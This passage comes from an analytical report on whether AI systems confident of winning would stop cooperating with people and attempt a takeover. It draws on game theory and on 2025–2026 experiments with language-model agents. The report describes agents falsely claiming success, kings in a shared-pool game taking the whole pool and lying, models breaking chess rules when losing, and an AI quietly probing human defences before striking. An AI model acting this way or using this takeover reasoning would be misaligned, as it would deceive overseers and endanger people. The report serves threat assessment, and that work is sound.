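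When plans differ in quality, comparing them also helps the agent find a better one. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each computer task 32 times, then asked several models to pick the attempt most likely to have worked. On the easier of two benchmarks, a random attempt worked 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen3.5-9B's picks and 65% for those of the much stronger GLM-5.2. But on one task from the harder benchmark, where only one of the 32 attempts had worked, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of them as successes and did no better than a random pick. The models were also judging finished work, which should be easier than judging plans.

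An agent can correct for the curse by moving each estimate towards the average for plans of that kind. If the true probabilities have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With m = 0.5, τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.15, an estimate of 0.73 falls to about 0.57, and the AI cooperates. But to make this correction, the AI has to know roughly how large its errors are, which usually means comparing many past estimates with what happened. The correction also doesn't fix a mistake that all the plans share. If all ten plans depend on a false belief that people can't trace the AI's copies, all ten estimates are too high.

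### Whether two confident sides should still fight

An opponent's behaviour can also reveal that an estimate is wrong. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two sides disagree about their relative strength, so that each expects to gain more by fighting than the other will concede. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that this disagreement, which scholars call mutual optimism, cannot explain war between rational opponents who both know that they are about to fight.

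A dice game illustrates this. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They then decide at the same time whether to play. If both agree, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody pays anything.

Alice might reason that a 4 is worth playing, since it beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to only two. But Bob can reason in the same way, so he will play only if he has at least a 4, and against those numbers her 4 can at best tie. Both therefore refuse to play with a 4. With only 5s and 6s left, a 5 can at best tie, so they refuse with a 5 as well. Two players who both hold 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither ever agrees to play, even with a 6.

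The general proof uses the same idea. Take all the situations in which both sides would choose to fight. Across these, let p be A's average chance of winning, x the average share A would get from a settlement, and a and b the two sides' average costs of fighting. A is willing to fight only if p − a ≥ x, and B only if 1 − p − b ≥ 1 − x. Adding the two gives

1 − a − b ≥ 1

which is impossible if fighting costs anything. At least one side should have realised that the other's willingness to fight was bad news.

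Fey and Ramsay assume that the two sides would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information, that both know when a war is about to start, and that either side can choose a settlement even if the other stands firm. The result still holds under some kinds of irrationality, such as when leaders ignore unwelcome information in certain ways. It can fail if the sides begin with different beliefs for reasons unrelated to evidence.

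Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject the assumption about settlements because it lets one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. They use the same kind of model as the earlier example in which A doesn't know whether B is weak or strong. They call A optimistic if it is sufficiently confident that B is weak, and B optimistic if B is strong. In the simplest version, war happens if and only if both are optimistic.

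Fey and Ramsay object that A stops being optimistic as soon as B rejects the demand. If A could then contact B, it would make a better offer, so war happens only because the model doesn't include a way for A to do this.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that one rejection may not be enough to change A's mind. Suppose B's chance of winning is 25%, 50% or 75%, each equally likely, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A does best to offer B 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. If B refuses, A learns that B is equally likely to be moderately or very strong. Offering 0.65 would now guarantee peace and leave A with 0.35. Offering 0.4 gives A an even chance of keeping 0.6 or fighting a war worth 0.15 to A, for an average of 0.375. A therefore makes the lower offer and risks war again.

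They also show that if a permanent hot line let A stop any war by making another offer, however poor, A would never have to concede anything. B would be stuck with the existing division even if it expected to gain by fighting.

Fey and Ramsay (2011) argue in a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. This is compatible with Slantchev and Tarar's result, which ties optimism closely to war in one model. The dispute is mostly about which model describes real crises.

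For an AI that acts alone, Slantchev and Tarar's assumption is more realistic, because people can't choose a settlement with an AI that has already begun to seize what it wants. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because an AI that hides its preparations never finds out whether people would have resisted, whereas Alice learns something about Bob's die when he agrees to play. Fey and Ramsay's reasoning is more useful when the AI makes an open demand. If people refuse although they look certain to lose, the AI should consider whether they have an off-switch it hasn't found.

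### Overconfidence in people

Human leaders do not always draw such inferences. In *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had volunteers play the leaders of rival countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, the players predicted how well they would do. On average they were overconfident, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women. Players with more testosterone also expected to do better, but this did not hold within either sex, so the hormone may not have been the cause.

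The experiment links overconfidence to aggression but does not show that one causes the other, since people who like to attack may also like to predict victory. The participants also had no real country at stake.

*The evolution of overconfidence* (2011), by Johnson and James Fowler, proposes a reason why people evolved to be so overconfident even though overconfidence can lead to needless fights. In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each individual claims the resource if it thinks it is the stronger, but it can't judge its rival's strength exactly. Overconfidence spreads when the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting, because a cautious individual gives up resources that its rival would not have claimed.

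Suppose two individuals can each claim a resource worth 10, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses 2. One of them has a 30% chance of winning a fight, and its rival will claim half the time. Claiming is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 10 − 2) = 5.5 on average, and staying out is worth 0. If this individual judges its chances correctly but claims only when it thinks it is stronger, it will stay out and do worse on average than if it had overestimated its strength and claimed.

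But the overconfident individual does better only because the rule is poor. An agent that compared expected utilities would claim the resource even while knowing it was probably weaker. So the model may help explain human overconfidence, but it gives no reason to think an expected utility maximiser would benefit from misjudging its strength. An AI could still acquire the bias by accident if its training rewarded bold attempts and barely penalised failures.

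### How well AI agents predict their own success

Researchers have recently begun to measure this directly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. After each attempt, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the code and estimated the chance that it was correct. Suvarna and colleagues instead asked models to estimate their chance of success before starting a task, based only on its description. The table shows results from the first experiment and from Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder of Suvarna and colleagues' two benchmarks, in which an agent works by typing commands into a computer.

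| Model | Tasks | Actual success rate | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 35% | 38 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 22% | 55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 27% | 34 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 41 points |

An overestimate of 15 points is enough to carry an AI with a true chance of 0.5 past a threshold of 0.6.

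The evidence is mixed on whether overconfidence goes away as models improve. GLM-5.2 was both the strongest and the least overconfident of the three models on Terminal-Bench. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks and found that all of them were overconfident. The more capable Claude models were less so, but there was no such trend among the GPT or Llama models. None of these experiments included the most capable models of late 2026, which may predict their own success more accurately.

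A second opinion from another AI may not help much. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before any work began, whether an attempt would succeed. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad work about equally, so the model got no better at telling them apart.

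The errors went in both directions. When an agent reviewed Claude Opus 4.5's work three quarters of the way through, it estimated a 17% chance of success on average, below the true rate of 27%. But its confidence had fallen both on tasks that later succeeded and on those that failed, so its lower confidence was nearly useless for predicting failure.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) found a similar problem in five models that answered hard research questions, mostly by searching the web. It measured how often a successful attempt had a higher stated confidence than a failed one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The figure was 85% at the end of the attempts but at most 60% halfway through. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence was about an approach they later dropped. The paper recommends letting an agent finish and then restarting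 it if its final confidence is low. An AI attempting a takeover would have to decide at the start, when its confidence is least informative, and it might not be able to restart.

Agents may also misreport what they have already done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) checked agents' claims against the actual state of the apps they were using. Among agent designs that announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures on one benchmark came with a claim of success. An agent that believed its own false claims would come to overestimate its abilities.

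All these measurements rely on models' stated confidence, which may differ from whatever guides their choices. Barkan and colleagues found that stated confidence predicted their models' decisions well, at least for programming contracts. They think overconfidence currently limits some dangers, because an AI that misjudges which actions will work is more likely to get caught. It would also have more trouble faking a particular score on an ability test, since it would fail some questions it meant to get right. But they warn that AIs' estimates could improve quickly.

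### Why practice is hard to get

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, showed one way to improve them. He trained a small model on simulated household tasks, in which it typed commands to find and move objects. At each step, the model stated its confidence c that it would eventually succeed. Part of its reward was

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A model earns the most from this rule by stating its true chance of success. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

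The training used 120 rounds of four tasks, with six attempts at each task, or 2,880 attempts in all. The model mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

An AI can't practise open conflict with people in this way. If its first attempt fails, people will probably shut it down or change their defences before it can try again. Goldstein contrasts this with human rivals, who often fight over the same land repeatedly and can learn from earlier wars.

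Even an AI that kept succeeding would need many successes to justify great confidence. If its chance of success on each attempt were only 95%, it would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 59 times in a row. So 59 straight successes would be reasonable evidence that its chance was above 95%. Showing in the same way that its chance was above 99% would take 299 straight successes.

An AI could run simulations, but it would have to build them from what it already knew about people's defences, and they might leave out the defences that matter most. Small thefts or escapes would teach it more about similar small acts than about how governments would respond to a takeover attempt, and each one might alert people.

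Not knowing the odds does not by itself deter an expected utility maximiser. Suppose an AI values success at 100, cooperation at 60 and failure at 0, so it stops cooperating if its chance of success is above 0.6. If it thinks that chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, it acts as if the chance were 0.7, and acting at once is worth 70. But if it could learn the true chance first, it would act at 0.9 and cooperate at 0.5, which is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75. It therefore has a reason to wait and quietly test people's defences, which gives people a chance to catch it before it acts.

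### The harm a failed attempt can do

People can win a conflict with an AI and still suffer badly. Suppose they would lose 100 in a successful takeover and 20 in a failed attempt, through damage to things such as hospitals or power grids. An AI with a 10% chance of success and a threshold of 0.6 for attacking would not attack if it knew its odds. If it believed its chance was 73%, it would attack, and people would lose an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. Most of that loss, 18, comes from failed attempts.

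A failed attempt may also be hard to contain. Goldstein, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that wars between people often stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping points, such as a coastline or the taboo on nuclear weapons. People and AIs may share few of these. For example, an AI might have no cities or civilians that people could spare in exchange for it sparing theirs. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

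Mistaken confidence also weakens deterrence. Suppose better security cuts an AI's chance of winning from 95% to 50%, which is low enough that it wouldn't attack if it knew. If it still believes its chance is 95%, it will attack anyway, and the risk of a takeover will fall only to 50% instead of disappearing. People may therefore want an AI to know that their defences are strong, although showing it how they work could help it get past them.

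## What experiments with AI agents have found

To test whether confidence makes an AI agent stop cooperating, an experimenter can keep the agent's goal the same, change only its strength or its chance of success, tell it the odds, and see whether it cooperates less as they improve.

Suppose a language model playing for points can accept a deal worth 60 or try to seize a prize worth 100, getting nothing if it fails. The experimenter tells it that the attempt has a 10% chance of success in one game, 20% in the next, and so on up to 90%. A model that maximises its expected points will switch from the deal to the attempt when the chance passes 60%. If the experimenter raises the deal to 80, it should switch when the chance passes 80%. A model that simply became bolder when told it was likely to succeed would switch at about the same point in both cases.

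Even a model that switched at the right points might not be weighing its odds. Language models learn from text that includes game theory textbooks and stories about kings and generals, so a model may do what a player in such a text would do. It may also follow a hint in its written instructions. A good test would use an unfamiliar game and neutral wording. Someone else would also have to lose when the model seized the prize, or the test would measure only the model's willingness to take risks. Barkan and colleagues offered models programming contracts and found that the models' choices roughly followed their own estimates of success, but no one else lost anything when a model accepted a contract.

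A limited search of studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that isolates how an agent's confidence in controlling outcomes affects its cooperation. Several come fairly close by varying the agent's power, the length of the game or what the agent gets without a deal.

### One strong player among weaker ones

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports the most closely related experiment. Four copies of a language model share a pool worth $120, which works like a fishery. The game lasts up to 12 rounds, and each player can take at most $30 per round. What they leave then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses permanently if they leave less than $12. A player's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of the total the group left.

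In the basic version, all four players have equal power and choose at the same time. Borah's other three versions give one player an advantage. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but still can't take more than $30. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything left. In the fourth version, the king also first tells the others how big the pool is, and can lie about it.

Borah tested eleven models, each of which played five games of every version.

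| Version | Games in which the pool lasted 12 rounds (out of 55) | Models whose pool lasted in all five games |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 52 | 10 |
| Boss | 36 | 6 |
| King | 15 | 2 |
| King who can lie | 7 | 0 |

Every player had the same payoff formula, and the same model played every role, so the change in the rules must have caused most of the drop. This seems at first to fit the argument about confident agents exactly.

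But most of the kings did badly for themselves. Suppose the other three players take $12 each and leave $84. A king that takes all of it gets $28 and ends the game. A king that takes $24 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120, and earns 24/3 + 60/4 = $23 for the round. It can repeat this for eleven rounds and take everything in the twelfth, for a total of 11 × 23 + 28 = $281. Even a completely selfish king should therefore hold back until the last round, like Olson's stationary bandit.

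GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of $72.60 in the first round, and the pool never survived for long afterwards. All four players together earned an average of $42 in these games, compared with about $258 each when they had equal power. In separate tests, Borah asked six of the models to choose between taking as much as possible at once and a sustainable strategy with a higher total payoff, and each answered correctly at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini could apparently work out that emptying the pool was a mistake, so its kings do not seem to have based their decisions on what they would earn.

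GPT-4o's kings came much closer to the selfish optimum. In the games that Borah examined most closely, they took about $15 in the eleventh round and about $75 in the twelfth. One king explained that there was no need to consider sustainability because it was the final month, and weaker players gave the same reason for taking more. The king could have taken everything in any round but did so only when it had no future income to lose, which supports the premise about punishment and dependence.

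The weaker players also changed their behaviour. When GPT-5 played against copies of itself with equal power, it took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 8% of its turns. When it played as one of a king's subjects, it did so in 64% of its turns, often reasoning that restraint was pointless if the king could take whatever was left. This reasoning contributed to the collapse of some of the pools.

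The prompt may explain some of the results. It gave the king "the sovereign right to extract any amount" and permission to take everything. Borah repeated the king games with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but called the players Agent A and Agent D, and the results hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini still took 98% of what the others left, and GPT-4o still took 30%. So neither model was just playing a greedy king, although a model might still treat permission to take everything as a suggestion. The prompt may also explain some of the lying. Kings played by six models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, but they had been told that the figure didn't need to be true.

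The sample is also effectively smaller than 55 games per version, because Borah turned off the random variation in the models' answers and some models earned exactly the same total in all five games. More importantly, the experiment varied how much power the strong player had, but a king's attempt to take the pool always succeeded, so no king ever had to consider a risk of failure such as 50%.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gradually increased inequality between two agents by widening the gap between their valuations. The agents cooperated while the gap was small, but once it was large enough, they suddenly switched to the choices that were best for each of them separately. This resembles the limit on inequality that Hauser and colleagues found for repeated games. But changing the agents' valuations changes what they want, so the experiment didn't hold their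 goals fixed.

In a version with more players, payoffs depended only on the sum of everyone's actions. The agents behaved somewhat erratically when the researchers told them this sum but not the individual actions, although they had all the information they needed to calculate the payoffs.

### Models that reason before they choose

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. If a model cooperates out of habit, more reasoning might reveal that it could gain by not cooperating. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this with several standard games.

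In their public-goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them all into a common pot. The pot doubles and all four players split it equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, whatever the others do, but if all four contribute, they end up with 200 each. The prompt explained these rules without giving the model a goal. The table shows how often models cooperated in this game and in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with 100 trials of each.

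| Models without and with reasoning | Public goods, without | Public goods, with | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its extended thinking mode | 99% | 93% | 100% | 96% |

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time after fifteen steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer reduced its contributions by more than half. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which would tend to make it keep its points.

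The experiment tests the argument's assumption that a capable AI will behave like a selfish maximiser. It does not test the effect of confidence in winning, because the four players are equally strong and each always scores more by keeping the points. Most of these models behaved more selfishly when they reasoned more, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, so the ability to reason does not automatically lead to selfish behaviour.

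We also can't tell from their behaviour whether the reasoning models worked out the selfish choice or remembered it, because textbooks give the same answer for a one-shot public-goods game.

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them the number of rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by keeping its own points while they contributed. GPT-4o gradually contributed less, and o1 somewhat more. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o initially contributed 95% of the time and o1 20%, but cooperation settled below 50%.

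Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added punishment. Seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds and receive 20 tokens in each round to contribute or keep. Before contributing, each chooses between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group where they can't. Punishing someone uses up one token and takes three from the target.

The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. Of these, o1-mini contributed the least. It gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time and chose the group with punishment only 28% of the time. It explained one of its decisions to contribute nothing by noting that the group without punishment had no way of enforcing cooperation. According to the argument, an agent would reason this way when nobody can punish it. But o1-mini had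 chosen that group itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have contributed if it couldn't avoid punishment.

The results for o3-mini also complicate the paper's title. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The researchers ran the high setting only once, so the increase may be chance, but we would expect a decrease if more reasoning always reduced cooperation.

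The prompt called the game "a public goods game", which could have prompted textbook answers. So the researchers also tested Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini with the game told as a story and with its numbers changed. Llama still mostly cooperated, and o1-mini still mostly didn't.

These groups did not rely much on punishment. People in a similar earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, whereas every model in this one rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o didn't punish at all. Li and Shirado also found that when one player had taken points from another, o1 gave up points to punish the offender in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o, although reasoning did not reduce this kind of punishment in every company's models. A group of AIs like the one meant to restrain Clippy would be a weak deterrent if its members were unwilling to give anything up to punish.

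### How long the game is likely to last

Repeated-game theory predicts that a selfish player will stop cooperating when the game is unlikely to continue, because the other player will have less chance to punish it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested this with tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The tournaments used the same payoffs as the matrix at the beginning of this report and varied the chance that each round would be the last.

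Each tournament began with 24 players, two of each kind. Ten of the kinds were well-known strategies such as grim trigger, and the other two were language models. A 10% chance of the game ending after each round has the same effect on a player's choice as a discount factor of 0.9. With these payoffs, a grim-trigger partner deters a player from defecting only if the player's discount factor is at least 0.5.

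| Chance that the match ends after each round | Equivalent discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o-mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini kept cooperating while the discount factor was above 0.5 and almost completely stopped when it was lower. GPT-4o-mini had the same information and became slightly more cooperative.

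The exact percentages should be read with some caution because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these tournaments only once. The mix of players also changed, since successful players gained copies after every phase. In the shortest matches, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o-mini had disappeared by the third phase. Part of Gemini's low cooperation rate therefore comes from playing against copies of itself and other defectors, which gave it more reason to defect.

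Both models were instructed to maximise their total score and given the chance of the match ending. Giving every player the same goal is useful for a test, but it means the models did not choose that goal. Gemini might have been calculating, or it might have been following standard advice about a famous game. The models' written explanations often mentioned the time left and the opponent's likely strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence of real reasoning, partly because the models faced unusual opponents that their training texts could not have described. GPT-4o-mini was presumably trained on much of the same advice and still cooperated, so knowing the advice is not enough to explain Gemini's behaviour.

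A fixed last round can have a similar effect. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), groups of three agents played ten-round games, and cooperation collapsed in the final rounds as the agents converged on selfish choices. GPT-4o's kings similarly waited until the last round. The agents in these games were no more powerful at the end than at the beginning, but they had less to lose. An AI that expects people to replace it soon also has less to lose, and that can matter as much as its confidence.

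### Stronger and weaker negotiators

A language model can be strong in a negotiation because it bargains well or because it has a good alternative to making a deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested bargaining skill by having models buy from and sell to one another. Larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and GPT-3.5 did worst in both roles. The choice of seller model affected the results more than the choice of buyer model.

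The stronger negotiators got better prices but still traded. This fits the bargaining model, in which extra strength first changes the terms of a deal. But the models had no option of taking the goods, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether strong models would do that instead of trading. It also compared different models, which may differ in much more than strength.

Other experiments put the same model in different bargaining positions. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers sometimes faced a monopoly. When they did, they paid higher prices and reached agreement less often. The deals might have failed because a confident seller demanded too much, as A did when it thought B was weak. However, a buyer can also prevent a deal by refusing a fair price, and a model may have learned from ordinary text that monopolists charge more.

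*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models tended to concede more when their bargaining position was strong and less when it was weak, almost the opposite of what the argument predicts. The experiment gave buyers and sellers better or worse outside options and more or less time pressure. Someone with a good alternative and plenty of time should be able to hold out for better terms, but the models' opening offers depended little on their position, and even weak sellers began with extremely high prices. As a buyer, o4-mini conceded most in a scenario where it had the advantage. Only GPT-4.1-nano was clearly more rigid when its position was stronger.

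These models seem to have followed a familiar bargaining script, with an extreme opening offer, some justification and then gradual concessions, instead of working out what they could get elsewhere. Ignoring an outside option can be sensible, since under the outside-option principle an alternative worth 30 makes no difference to someone who expects 50 from the deal. But the principle doesn't explain why a model would concede more because its position had improved.

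*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tried to determine whether models bargain from habit or calculation by tripling the profit that a buyer and a seller could divide. The assumption was that a calculating model would bargain harder when more money was at stake, while a model with a trained habit would take about the same percentage. Three OpenAI models took about as long to reach agreement as before, and the effect on the buyer's advantage depended on how capable the model was.

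Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. In theory, two equally patient negotiators with no outside options would split a profit equally whether it was 30 or 90, so a model that takes the same percentage of a larger sum might be calculating correctly. Changing the size of the profit is therefore a weaker test than changing what each side gets if the talks fail.

### Aggression by the losing side

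In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the two models in a game announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do, which could be different. Their options ranged from complete surrender to a full nuclear attack. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. Conflict sped up when both sides had shown that they meant what they said, although many theories of deterrence would predict the reverse.

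The deadlines had a large effect. Claude won all of its open-ended games against the other models but only 33% of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive with unlimited time but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid losing at the deadline.

This kind of change can happen without any increase in confidence if the success threshold falls. When a deadline means that an agent will certainly lose by holding back, the threshold drops to zero, and attacking is better however small the chance of success. A weak agent that would otherwise lose can therefore be more aggressive than a strong one.

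Desperation may explain why some models in a 2025 chess study broke the rules when they were losing or had been told that ordinary play would fail. To separate desperation from confidence, an experimenter would have to keep the value of playing by the rules the same and change only the chance that cheating would work.

The nuclear games can't show this either, because neither country was clearly the stronger. One had better technology and the other had larger conventional forces. The prompts also described one country's leaders as willing to take risks, and some scenarios included a warning that backing down could lose the country its allies. A model that followed these descriptions closely would tend to escalate. The models may also have drawn on the large literature about Cold War crises, although they were more willing to use nuclear weapons than real leaders have been since 1945. Nothing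 real was at stake in the games, so the models' choices may be a poor guide to what they would do with real weapons.
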